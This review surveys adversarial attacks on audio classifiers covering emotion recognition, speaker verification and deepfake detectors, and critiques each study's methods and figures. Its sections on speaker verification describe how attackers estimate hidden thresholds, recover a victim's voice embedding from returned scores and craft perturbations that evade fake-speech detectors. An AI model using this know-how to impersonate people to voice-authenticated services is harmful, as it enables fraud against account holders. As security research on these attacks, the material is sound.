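sₜ = tanh(U xₜ + W sₜ₋₁)

U and W are matrices of weights, and tanh squeezes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The classifier uses only the last state, sₙ, so an early frame i can affect the label only through all the states in between. By the chain rule, that effect contains a product with one factor per frame:

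∂sₙ/∂sᵢ = ∂sₙ/∂sₙ₋₁ · … · ∂sᵢ₊₁/∂sᵢ

Each factor is the slope of tanh, which lies between 0 and 1, multiplied by W, so it can be larger than 1. Gong and Poellabauer leave W out of their bound and infer that no factor is larger than 1 and that the product must approach zero as the recording gets longer. The second conclusion wouldn't follow even if the first were true, because all the factors could equal 1.

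Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, include the recurrent weights. With tanh, the gradient must vanish if W always shrinks the state it multiplies. If W can amplify the state, the gradient may vanish or explode. Take a single neuron whose tanh slope stays at 0.8:

- With a recurrent weight of 1, each frame contributes a factor of 0.8. Over the 149 steps from the first frame to the last, the gradient shrinks to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its size.
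- With a weight of 1.5, the factor is 1.2, and the gradient grows about 6 × 10¹¹ times.

The vanishing is therefore something that Gong and Poellabauer observed in their trained model, not something that must happen in every recurrent network.

WaveRNN's LSTM layer is more complicated than this example. It stores information in a cell, and at every frame a *forget gate* multiplies the cell's content by a number between 0 and 1. After 149 steps, 22% of the original content remains if that number is always 0.99, but only 0.05% remains if it is always 0.95. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) also traces the vanishing gradients of LSTMs to the forget gate.

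One of their experiments suggests that the early part of a recording may still be vulnerable to attack when its gradient has vanished, because a model can depend on input for which the gradient is close to zero. They trained an LSTM on artificial sequences of 100 steps whose only useful information was in the middle. It classified 98.6% of them correctly, so it clearly used that information, but its gradients showed no measurable overlap with the middle part.

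### Why frame-by-frame outputs help

DeepSpeech also contains LSTM layers, yet Carlini and Wagner could use its gradient to adjust whole recordings. DeepSpeech has an output for every frame, so a sample near the start affects the outputs next to it, and the gradient for that sample doesn't have to propagate back from the end of the recording.

If the loss is a sum of separate losses for each frame, as Pascanu and colleagues write it, the gradient for frame i is:

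∂ℓ/∂xᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂xᵢ

The last terms may vanish, but the first contains no product over later states. WaveRNN has only the final term, because it gives a single answer at the end. (The CTC loss isn't a simple sum over frames, but it has the same short paths.)

The original model by Trigeorgis and colleagues estimated emotion every 40 milliseconds, so it should also have been less affected. Reducing its output to one label per recording probably made the problem worse.

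### A substitute without recurrence

Gong and Poellabauer computed their perturbations on a second model, WaveCNN. It has the same front end as WaveRNN, but joins the results from all the frames and passes them through six more convolutional layers instead of an LSTM. WaveCNN doesn't process the frames one after another through a long chain of states, and its gradient was clearly above zero across the whole recording.

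Gong and Poellabauer trained WaveCNN and WaveRNN separately and found them about equally accurate. The attack on WaveCNN is white-box, while the attack on WaveRNN relies on transfer. They suggest that transfer works because the shared front-end design leads both models to learn similar filters, but they did not compare the filters or test a model with a different front end.

It is unclear how much the substitute helped, since the paper reports no attack computed on WaveRNN itself. The fast gradient sign method can still work with small slopes because it uses only their signs. Even a tiny slope moves its sample by the full ε, unless the slope is rounded to zero.

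### Results on ten speakers

The recordings came from IEMOCAP, a database of acted dialogues with 10,039 utterances by five men and five women. The average utterance lasts 4.46 seconds, and Gong and Poellabauer padded or cut each one to six seconds. They used 20% of the recordings for testing, which came to about 2,000 for gender, 440 for emotion and 730 for speaker identity.

They simplified two of the tasks so that the models would do well before the attack. The emotion classifier only had to tell anger from sadness, and the speaker classifier only had to distinguish four people.

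| Task | ε | WaveRNN error (transfer) | WaveCNN error (white-box) | Error from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry or sad | 0.015 | 16% → 48% | 15% → 42.5% | 50% |
| Male or female | 0.02 | 12% → 31% | 12% → 25% | 50% |
| Which of four speakers | 0.032 | 31% → 62% | 29% → 44% | 75% |

At ε = 0.02, WaveRNN's error rate on emotion reached 51% and WaveCNN's reached 46.5%. On the two-label tasks, the gender and emotion classifiers had similar error rates before the attack, but the emotion classifiers were much easier to disrupt, so accuracy without an attack is a poor predictor of robustness.

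Error rates after an attack include mistakes the model would have made anyway. WaveRNN classified 84% of the emotion clips correctly before the attack and 52% after it, so the attack must have caused errors on at least 38% of the clips the model had classified correctly. The corresponding minimum is 22% for gender and 45% for speaker identity.

The perturbations did more damage to WaveRNN than to WaveCNN, although they were computed from WaveCNN's gradient. Attacks usually do more damage to the model they were computed on. The feature-based attack on Whisper-small, for example, was much less effective on wav2vec 2.0. As ε increased, WaveCNN's error rose steadily, whereas WaveRNN's hardly changed until ε passed a certain level, then jumped.

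### How loud is 0.02?

An ε of 0.02 is larger than it sounds because it applies to audio scaled to between 0 and 1. If the program maps all 65,536 values of the 16-bit range onto this scale, the attack moves every sample by about 1,311 values. By comparison, in a well-known image example, Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by one step on the 8-bit scale.

The program may instead have stretched each recording to fill the scale, since Gong and Poellabauer don't specify the method. A recording that runs from −10,000 to 10,000 covers 20,000 values, and 0.02 of that is 400. The table shows both cases for such a recording, assuming an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1,000:

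| Scaling | Change to each sample | Peak level relative to the recording | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole 16-bit range | 1,311 | −18 dB | −2 dB |
| Each recording separately | 400 | −28 dB | 8 dB |

The peak level of −28 dB is close to the average of −31 dB for Carlini and Wagner's first attack, but the noise is probably much louder because the fast gradient sign method moves practically every sample by the full amount, whereas an optimised perturbation reaches its peak only occasionally. Gao and colleagues disrupted Whisper at a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB, with noise far quieter than in either case here. Two full steps without clipping could raise the noise by up to another 6 dB.

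The hiss would be most obvious in the padding, where there is no speech to mask it. Padding takes up about 1.5 of the six seconds for an average utterance.

### The listening test

Ten people listened to five clips with the perturbation at ε = 0.02, five with equally loud white noise, and five rebuilt from MFCCs without any attack. They judged the speaker's emotion and gender and whether the speech sounded natural. Each percentage is based on 50 judgements.

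| Version | Emotion correct | Gender correct | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| White noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rebuilt from MFCCs | 84% | 58% | 6% |

Listeners did little better than guessing at the speaker's gender, which is good evidence against rebuilding speech from MFCCs. They probably did so poorly because MFCCs discard most of the information about pitch.

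The listening test is weak evidence that the perturbation is hard to hear. Listeners didn't have to say whether a clip contained noise, and they had no original to compare it with. They also judged every clip with white noise to be natural, so they evidently didn't take "natural" to mean "free of noise". Gong and Poellabauer describe the perturbation as sounding like normal noise. A listener might blame it on a poor microphone, so an attacker might not need it to be inaudible.

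### An attack or just noise?

The experiment lacks an important control, because Gong and Poellabauer played white noise to people but report no result for classifiers given the same noise. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the errors came from the carefully chosen signs and how many from the loudness of the hiss. Kurakin and colleagues note that image classifiers make far more errors on adversarial images than on noisy ones, but this doesn't establish that the same is true of WaveRNN.

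WaveRNN's results look somewhat like the effect of ordinary noise. Its error stayed flat and then jumped, and it was higher than the error of the model the attack was designed for. A transferred perturbation could also cause this pattern if it must reach a certain strength before changing the LSTM's state. Testing both models with random changes of +ε and −ε would distinguish between the two explanations.

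Gong and Poellabauer treat 50% and 75% as the highest possible error rates for two and four labels. These are the error rates of random guessing, and a successful attack can exceed them because it pushes each recording towards a wrong answer. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate to 99% for a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. An error rate near 50% with two equally common labels means that the output no longer gives any information about the speaker's emotion, since a classifier that labelled every noisy clip "angry" would have about the same error rate.

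The speaker results also don't show that the burglar's attack would work. The untargeted attack made the model confuse four speakers with one another, but a burglar needs the lock to identify him as a particular resident. The attack would also have to work after the sound was played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone, whereas Gong and Poellabauer fed their files directly to the models.

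The models were small even for their time. Based on its published layer sizes, WaveRNN has roughly 0.3 million parameters, compared with about 1.5 million for the model by Trigeorgis and colleagues. Before any attack, WaveRNN misidentified the speaker in almost a third of the clips. Later studies tested more emotions and stronger attacks, and researchers have also attacked speech foundation models.

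## How far attacks degrade emotion recognition

Gong and Poellabauer's classifiers distinguished only anger from sadness. Later studies covered more emotions, more languages and stronger attacks. They all report large drops in accuracy, but the broadest comparison altered spectrograms without testing whether the changes still work once converted to audio.

### Everyday noise

In *Adversarial Machine Learning And Speech Emotion Recognition*, Latif, Rana and Qadir (2018) used noise from a café, a meeting and a station as perturbations. Their LSTM classifier takes a standard set of acoustic measurements as input. They argued that gradients are hard to pass back through such measurements, so they chose a black-box attack. They estimated the background noise already in each clip, gave the new noise the same mean and variance, and multiplied it by a factor ε between 0.1 and 2 before adding it.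 At ε = 2, the clip has about five times as much noise power as before, an increase of 7 dB.

The classifier sorted speech into positive and negative emotions. At ε = 2, its error rate rose from 32% to 57% on FAU-AIBO, a set of recordings of children talking to a robot dog, and from 44% to 67% on IEMOCAP.

The 67% error rate is surprising because guessing would give 50%, given that Latif and colleagues average the accuracy for the two classes. The noise must have pushed clips towards the wrong label, although nobody had optimised it to do so. Perhaps it made sad clips resemble neutral ones, which count as positive, and happy clips resemble angry ones. Latif and colleagues don't investigate this.

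Five listeners compared 200 noisy clips with the originals and heard no difference for 96% of the IEMOCAP clips and 91% of the FAU-AIBO clips. These clips covered a range of ε values, so the noise may have been easier to hear at ε = 2, where the classifier did worst.

Latif and colleagues also tested three defences. Adding random noise to the training data lowered the error rate by 3 to 11 percentage points. Training on clips with the café, meeting and station noise helped more. A *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network removes the noise and another is trained to distinguish the result from clean speech, worked best. With the GAN, error rates were 35–38% on FAU-AIBO and 46–49% on IEMOCAP.

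The GAN had trained on the same three noises, so these results don't show that it would remove others. Even with the GAN, the IEMOCAP classifier was at most four percentage points better than guessing. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two sets of error rates without a defence, which differ by up to 13 percentage points.

### Seven attacks on spectrograms

Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, trained separate classifiers for German, Italian and English on acted speech from EmoDB, EMOVO and RAVDESS respectively. Each classifier combines convolutional layers with an LSTM and chooses among five emotions. Its input is the log-mel spectrogram of a three-second clip, a grid of 128 bands by 261 frames, or 33,408 values.

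They applied seven untargeted attacks, all designed for images, to these grids. Two were the fast gradient sign method and its many-step version, the basic iterative method. The others were:

- **DeepFool** treats the model as linear near the current input, takes the shortest step to the nearest decision boundary, and repeats this until the label changes.
- **The saliency-map attack** (JSMA) calculates how each value affects each label. It then changes the values that do most to raise a wrong label's score and lower the right one's.
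- **The Carlini-Wagner attack** is the image method that the two researchers later adapted for DeepSpeech.
- **PixelAttack** changes at most ten values here and finds them by evolutionary search. It needs the model's scores but not its parameters.
- **BoundaryAttack** starts from a heavily altered input that the model already gets wrong, then moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. It needs only the label.

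With two labels, DeepFool's step has a short formula. If f(x) is the difference between their scores, the step is:

r = −f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

For example, if the difference is 0.6 and the gradient has length 2, the estimated distance to the boundary is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3.

The table gives each classifier's accuracy under the most damaging settings. Facchinetti and colleagues had standardised the spectrograms, so a change of 1 is one standard deviation.

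| Attack | German | Italian | English | Average change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% | 0 |
| Fast gradient sign | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 0.20–1.07 |
| Basic iterative | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% | 0.15–0.16 |
| DeepFool | 6.1% | 8.6% | 5.2% | 1.1–1.9 |
| Saliency map | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 0.002–0.003 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 0.03–0.05 |
| PixelAttack (black-box) | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 0.0006–0.0009 |
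| BoundaryAttack (black-box) | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% | 0.8–1.3 |

The five white-box attacks reduced average accuracy to 6.4% for German, 6.8% for Italian and 6.7% for English, far below the 20% expected from guessing. The saliency-map attack did the most damage with very small changes. Its average change was equivalent to moving roughly 70 to 100 of the 33,408 values by one standard deviation each.

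DeepFool's results look wrong, because it is designed to find small perturbations but its perturbations were more than 30 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner attack's. This may be because the classifiers output probabilities. When a model is almost certain, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the input, so the gradient is close to zero and DeepFool greatly overestimates the distance to the decision boundary.

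The low accuracies under BoundaryAttack are also less impressive than they look, because the attack starts from inputs that the model already gets wrong. A better measure is how close it can bring those inputs to the originals. After its limit of 100 rounds, they still differed from the originals by around one standard deviation on average, about as much as the spectrograms vary.

### From spectrogram back to sound

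An altered spectrogram may not match any real sound. Each frame covers 368 samples and a new one starts every 184, so neighbouring frames share half their samples. Editing the audio to change one spectrogram value will usually change neighbouring values too, but the saliency-map attack and PixelAttack can change values one at a time.

Facchinetti and colleagues turned some altered spectrograms back into audio. They report that listeners can usually tell these clips from the originals because the altered ones are noticeably quieter, but they don't report running the classifiers on them. The 1–2% accuracy therefore applies only to an attacker who can change the spectrogram inside the software, and such an attacker could probably change the predicted emotion directly.

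Ren, Baird and colleagues also attacked spectrograms in 2020, using Italian speech and the fast gradient sign method. According to Facchinetti and colleagues, the models' average recognition rate across emotions fell from 0.8 to 0.2 as ε increased.

### Shared speakers and copied recordings

Studies of emotion recognition often test models on speakers who are not in the training data. Facchinetti and colleagues instead split the clips at random because the datasets have different numbers of actors (10 in EmoDB, 6 in EMOVO and 24 in RAVDESS). The same voices therefore appear in training and testing.

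The same recordings probably appear in both the training and test sets. To get more data, Facchinetti and colleagues made eight copies of every recording, four with a different speed and four with a different pitch. Only 339 original German recordings were left after they removed some emotions, but the German test set contains 837 clips, so it must include copies. If they split originals and copies at random, with 64% going into training, the chance that a test clip has no other version in the training set is 0.36⁸, or about 0.03%.

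Even without an attack, the classifiers would therefore probably be less accurate on new speakers than the reported figures of around 90%. In EMOVO's listening tests, people identified 80% of the acted emotions, compared with the Italian classifier's 87%, although the listeners chose from seven emotions and the classifier from five.

The comparison between languages is weak because each language has only one dataset and one classifier, and only happiness and disgust appear in all three sets of labels. Facchinetti and colleagues suggest that English may be the most vulnerable language, but average accuracy under the white-box attacks was slightly lower for German.

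They also found little difference in vulnerability between male and female speech. White-box attacks did more damage to male speech in 9 of 15 comparisons, and a fair coin would give at least 9 heads in 15 tosses about 30% of the time. PixelAttack was an exception, leaving an accuracy of 42% for women and 23% for men in English, but in Italian, women's speech was slightly more vulnerable.

### Attacks on the waveform with new speakers

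In *STAA-Net*, Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems by altering samples and testing on speakers who were not in the training data. They used four emotions from IEMOCAP and seven from DEMoS, a collection of Italian speech. They attacked two small networks and two speech foundation models, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Before the attacks, accuracy was 51–67% on IEMOCAP and 72–92% on DEMoS.

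One of their attacks, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), works much like the basic iterative method. With 20 steps, it succeeded against wav2vec 2.0 on 92% of the IEMOCAP clips and 99% of the DEMoS clips while changing less than a quarter of the samples. Emotion classifiers are therefore also vulnerable when the attacker changes the sound itself and the speakers are new.

Changing only one sample in an audio file succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, but changing a single spectrogram value had lowered the accuracy of Facchinetti and colleagues' English classifier from 91% to 52%. The models and limits differ, but one spectrogram value summarises hundreds of samples, so attacks that change very few values are much easier on spectrograms than on audio files.

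STAA-Net itself is a trained network that produces a perturbation in about 0.01 seconds. One part chooses how much to change each sample (v), and another chooses which samples to change (m, a list of zeros and ones):

δ = v · m, multiplied sample by sample

Against wav2vec 2.0, the network had a lower success rate than PGD, at 76% on DEMoS, but its perturbations transferred better. When Chang and colleagues trained it against wav2vec 2.0, it succeeded against WavLM on 52% of the DEMoS clips, compared with 34% for PGD. They suggest that an attacker could use the network's speed to disrupt live speech. However, the network takes a whole recording as input, so the attacker would still have to know the speech in advance.

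The perturbations were also loud. On wav2vec 2.0, their peaks were about 17 to 20 dB below the recording's peak, roughly four to five times as large as Carlini and Wagner's average of −31 dB. Chang and colleagues treat about 20 dB as imperceptible but did not test this with listeners.

Quieter perturbations can be just as damaging. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, report that attacks at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB reduced the accuracy of undefended foundation models from about 70% to about 1% on four emotions.

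### When is an emotion label wrong?

The success of an attack is harder to judge for emotion recognition than for speech recognition, because people can check which words a speaker said, but emotion labels depend on judgement. For example, if two of three raters hear sadness in a clip and the third hears a neutral voice, the dataset labels the clip "sad". A perturbation that changes the classifier's answer to "neutral" then counts as a successful attack, even though one of the raters would agree with the new answer.

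Researchers also choose which emotion labels to use, whereas an audio language model can describe an emotion in its own words. Chang and colleagues merged excitement into happiness, and Latif and colleagues counted neutral speech as positive. Facchinetti and colleagues removed anger from all three datasets, partly to balance the number of clips per emotion. The same prediction may therefore count as an error in one study but not in another.

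Low accuracy before the attack makes the results harder to interpret. Latif and colleagues' IEMOCAP classifier was right 56% of the time when choosing between two labels, so it had little accuracy to lose. Models are also likely to have lower confidence on ambiguous clips, so a smaller perturbation may be enough to change the label.

The perturbation might also change the emotion people hear. Hiss can make a voice sound harsher. A drop in volume, as in Facchinetti and colleagues' rebuilt clips, can make it sound calmer or sadder. If listeners also hear a different emotion, the classifier's new answer may be correct.

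Latif and colleagues assumed that background noise leaves the emotion unchanged, but asked listeners only whether the clips differed. Gong and Poellabauer did ask about emotion, but anger and sadness are easy to tell apart. A better test would have listeners label the original and altered clips separately, and count an attack as successful only if the listeners' labels stayed the same while the classifier's changed.

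### Depression and other health conditions

Facchinetti and colleagues warn that an attack could make a patient with depression appear healthy. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test such an attack on a speech classifier for depression, and new studies devoted to attacking emotion classifiers are also scarce. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) deals with a different threat, in which the attacker plants synthetic speech in the training data.

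The closest evidence is from models that detect speech disorders, which Amiri and Kodrasi attacked in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Automatic Pathological Speech Detection Approaches* (2024). They used automatic measures of sound quality to judge whether the perturbations were imperceptible. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025), a review, describes the models as highly vulnerable and reports that adversarial training did not make them more robust.

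Some dementia research uses similar methods to protect patients. *ClaritySpeech* (2025) aims to hide signs of dementia from classifiers. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) aims to hide the speaker's identity and words while keeping the signs needed for diagnosis.

Health classifiers may also be responding to cues other than illness, such as background noise. *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (2024) points out that datasets can contain different background noise for healthy speakers and patients, which makes tests of the classifiers inconclusive. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) looks for cues unrelated to speech in five clinical datasets, including one for depression. If a classifier has learned to recognise a particular clinic's noise, an attacker may only need to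 imitate that noise, without changing anything in the voice that relates to the illness.

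## Attacks on speaker recognition and fake-speech detectors

Attacks on speaker recognition are easier to score than attacks on emotion classifiers, because who is speaking is a matter of fact, while listeners can disagree about an emotion. They are also more useful to criminals, because some banks and phones use voice to verify identity.

### Embedding, score and threshold

A speaker verifier has to work for people whose voices were not in its training data, so it can't just choose from a fixed list of names. Instead, a neural network F turns each recording into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes the voice rather than the words. When a customer enrols, the system stores the embedding t of their voice. When somebody later claims to be that customer, the system computes the embedding of the new recording v and compares the two, usually by cosine similarity:

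S(v) = F(v) · t / (‖F(v)‖ · ‖t‖)

The score S(v) is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the speaker if the score reaches a threshold θ.

Lowering the threshold admits more impostors but rejects fewer legitimate users. Developers often set it where the two kinds of error are equally frequent, and the error rate at that point is the *equal error rate* (EER). *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists such thresholds, as distances, for five open-source verifiers. If distance means one minus similarity, a similarity score of only 0.33 to 0.39 was enough to be accepted, or 0.45 to 0.51 at a stricter setting, so an attacker doesn't need a close match.

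### A score pushed over the threshold

Suppose the threshold θ is 0.35 and an attacker's three-second clip scores 0.28 against Anna's stored embedding, so the system rejects it. The clip has 48,000 samples, scaled to between −1 and 1, and the slope of the score with respect to each sample has an average size of 0.001. If the attacker moves every sample by 0.002, or about 66 steps on the 16-bit scale, in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by roughly 0.002 × 48,000 × 0.001 = 0.096. This brings it to about 0.376, and the system accepts the attacker as Anna.

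*Verification* checks a recording against one enrolled speaker and gives a yes-or-no answer. *Closed-set identification* always names the enrolled speaker with the highest score. *Open-set identification* does the same but rejects the recording if that score is below θ. If Ben is also enrolled and the altered clip scores 0.40 for him, it still passes verification as Anna, but both kinds of identification name Ben.

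Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, therefore give each task its own loss, where Sₜ is the target's score and Sᵢ the score of any other enrolled speaker:

- closed-set identification: max Sᵢ − Sₜ
- verification: θ − Sₜ
- open-set identification: max(θ, max Sᵢ) − Sₜ

In the example, the verification loss falls from 0.07 to −0.026, and the attack succeeds at any value below zero. An attacker who wants a safety margin κ continues until the loss reaches −κ.

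### When the threshold is secret

FakeBob, an attack by Chen and colleagues, is black-box but requires the system to return its scores. At each step, it estimates the gradient from 50 queries, using random changes to all the audio samples at once, and then moves each sample up or down according to the sign of the estimate.

Systems don't normally reveal θ, so FakeBob estimates it first:

1. Submit a voice that the system rejects, and note its highest score.
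2. Set a goal one tenth of that score higher.
3. Perturb the voice until it reaches the goal or the system accepts it.
4. If the system still rejects it, raise the goal by the same amount and repeat step 3. Otherwise, use the accepted score as the estimate.

One system, whose scores are not cosines, had a true threshold of 1.45, and the estimate was 1.47. The estimates took up to 13.4 minutes.

Chen and colleagues' claim that existing gradient attacks can't handle a threshold is only partly true. In the verification loss, the threshold θ is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient, so an attacker could raise the score until the system accepts. Estimating θ matters more for building in a margin, and for open-set identification, where the attacker has to know whether θ or a rival speaker's score is higher.

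### What FakeBob achieved

FakeBob succeeded in 99% of its attacks on two older kinds of open-source system, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 dB for open-set identification. On the slower of the two, it needed 32 steps on average when the attacker and target were the same gender and 140 when they weren't. Both systems had loose thresholds that accepted roughly one impostor in ten even without an attack, so the result on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service, is more convincing. Talentedsoft accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors, yet every attack on it worked, after 2,500 queries on average.

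Microsoft Azure's service returned no numerical scores, so Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on their own system and relied on them transferring to Azure. For open-set identification, 26% of the examples passed as the target, with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 6.8 dB. For verification, Azure gave no decision on 190 of 200 examples because they were too noisy, and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports a 10% success rate based on those ten, which is 0.5% of all attempts.

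Louder examples also worked when played through a loudspeaker. One open-source system accepted all of them at up to 1 metre, 70% at 2 metres and 10% at 8 metres. On Azure, 70% worked, but this test used only examples that had already succeeded as files, so the rate for all examples is nearer 18%.

Most people (85%) heard noise in the adversarial examples that still worked after playback, compared with 11% for clean speech. When asked whether two clips came from the same person, listeners said yes for 55% of the pairs with an adversarial example and 54% of the unaltered pairs. Since they recognised barely half of the unaltered pairs as the same speaker, the test couldn't have detected a small change in the voice.

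### Searching among voices

FakeBob searches over tens of thousands of waveform samples, most of which have little to do with the speaker's identity. Hwang and colleagues search over embeddings instead. They fine-tuned a speech synthesiser to turn an embedding back into a voice, so each small step in the search produces a slightly different speaker.

Against the five open-source verifiers, this attack took an average of about 300 queries per success at the equal-error threshold, while a search through samples took 6,300. Both always succeeded eventually. At the stricter threshold, the averages rose to 800 and 13,600 queries.

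A second version uses only 50 queries, all chosen in advance. Each returned score is approximately the product of an embedding the attacker knows and the victim's embedding. The 50 scores therefore give 50 linear equations, which the attacker solves to estimate the victim's embedding. A single synthesised clip based on that estimate passed in 62% to 92% of cases, depending on the verifier, and in 17% to 60% at the stricter threshold.

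The attacker doesn't need a recording of the victim, but the system has to return precise scores, which commercial services may not do. Hwang and colleagues asked for permission to test some of these services but did not get it.

### One second of noise for any speaker

All these attacks prepare a sound in advance. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, instead wanted a perturbation that an attacker could play while someone else is talking. Their attack is white-box and targets an x-vector system, which averages a network's output over the whole recording to get an embedding. The system identifies speakers from a closed set of 109 and was right 92.8% of the time before the attack.

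The perturbation is one second long. The program repeats it and cuts it off where the speech ends, so it fits an utterance of any length:

δ = crop([d, d, d, …], length of x)

where d is the one-second sound. Training goes through utterances by many speakers and adjusts d whenever the system doesn't yet name the target. To prepare for playback, each training step also applies the echoes of a randomly chosen position in a simulated room.

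Xie and colleagues trained one such sound for each of the 109 possible targets. The table gives average success rates:

| Peak level relative to the speech | As a file | In the simulated room, trained with echoes |
|---|---|---|
| −19 dB | 99.95% | 90.2% |
| −23 dB | 98.4% | 86.2% |
| −34 dB | 83.8% | 78.3% |

When training did not include echoes, the loudest version succeeded only 1.3% of the time in the simulated room. The averages combine targets with different success rates, which ranged from 53% to 95% for files at −34 dB.

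The simulation is easier than a real attack. The training and test positions were all in the same room, which measured 5 by 5 by 3 metres. The program also added the perturbation to the speech before applying one set of echoes to both, as if they came from the same place. Sound from a loudspeaker hidden near a victim would echo differently from the victim's voice. The loudspeaker would also start its one-second loop at an arbitrary moment, whereas the formula always starts it with the utterance.

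The attack takes 0.015 seconds to launch, while computing a new perturbation takes at least 15 seconds. This makes it at least 1,000 times as fast, though Xie and colleagues mistakenly put the figure at 100. They call the noise nearly imperceptible but ran no listening test. At −19 dB, its peak is about four times as high as in Carlini and Wagner's average attack.

### Does a false transcript change the speaker?

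A perturbation designed to change a speech recognizer's transcript might also make the speaker harder to identify. Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, tested this by running Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech with recordings of 109 people and 16 target phrases. They compared each altered recording with the original, using two speaker models that played no part in the attack. They set the threshold so that one in 1,000 comparisons between different people would be accepted as a match.

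| Phrase that DeepSpeech was made to hear | Recordings | Still matched (ECAPA-TDNN) | Still matched (ResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| open the door | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| do go big bag dig | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| shhh she sees the sea fish | 109 | 99% | 100% |
| call emergency services | 109 | 97% | 98% |
| glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf | 95 | 84% | 96% |
| a 19-word sentence about a wizard | 81 | 44% | 72% |

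Dar and colleagues report that target phrases with hissing sounds such as "s" and "sh", affricates such as "j", or contrasts such as "b" and "p" make the speaker's identity unstable, while phrases rich in vowels preserve it.

The table gives little support for this. "Shhh she sees the sea fish" is full of hissing sounds, yet at most one of the 109 recordings stopped matching. Length and noise explain the pattern better. A longer phrase puts more letters into the same recording, which Carlini and Wagner had found requires a louder perturbation. For the longest phrases, the signal-to-noise ratio fell to about 15 dB. Random noise of the same strength might have disturbed the speaker models just as much, but this was not tested. Isolating the effect of the sounds would require phrases of equal length and equally loud perturbations.

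If an attacker alters a recording of a device's owner so that it transcribes as a short command such as "open the door", the voice still matches the owner's. Checking the speaker would therefore not stop this attack.

### Cloned and replayed voices

An attacker can also get past a verifier without exploiting any weakness in its network or needing its gradients or scores. A *replay* attack plays a recording of the victim, and *voice cloning* synthesises new speech in the victim's voice. Both present audio that resembles the victim's voice, which the verifier was trained to accept.

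Chen and colleagues point out that someone nearby who knows the victim may notice a cloned voice, whereas an adversarial example still sounds like the attacker. When the attacker phones a bank's automated system, nobody who knows the victim is listening, so cloning is simpler.

Attackers can combine voice cloning with adversarial filtering. *Malacopula* (2024) describes a filter that makes cloned speech more likely to pass a verifier. The filter depends on the cloning method and the victim, but not on the words, so the attacker can compute it once and reuse it for any sentence.

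### How fake-speech detectors decide

To stop cloned voices, a system can run a second model that classifies speech as genuine or synthetic. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, describe how these detectors developed. Early ones computed spectral features and passed them to a separate classifier, so they worked only if those features exposed the traces of synthesis. Raw-waveform detectors such as RawNet2 learn their own filters from the samples. AASIST, a later model, uses a graph to link clues from different frequencies and times. Other detectors start from speech foundation models such as wav2vec 2.0.

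The attack is the same as on a verifier, except that the score now measures how genuine the speech seems. Given a fake v that the detector catches, the attacker looks for a small δ that lifts the score over the threshold τ:

s(v + δ) ≥ τ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A perturbation added to cloned speech only has to hide the traces of synthesis, because the cloning has already made the voice resemble the victim's.

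A single filter can help many fake recordings evade detection. Panariello, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Malafide*, optimised a filter with few coefficients for each synthesis method. The filters preserved the speaker's voice and made detectors' error rates about ten times as high, even for detectors they had not been optimised on. Systems with detectors based on self-supervised models were more resistant.

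### Twelve detectors and eight attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (September 2025), Uddin, Farooq and Malik compared six raw-waveform and six spectrogram-based detectors. They trained the detectors on ASVspoof 2019, ASVspoof 2021 and CodecFake, and tested them on those datasets as well as WaveFake and the 2024 edition of ASVspoof. Four of the attacks were ordinary audio processing, and four used gradients.

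The table gives the average *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine recording. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech.

| Attack | Raw waveform | Spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Pitch shift | 0.57 | 0.50 |
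| Median filter | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Random noise | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Fewer bits per sample | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 | 0.37 |

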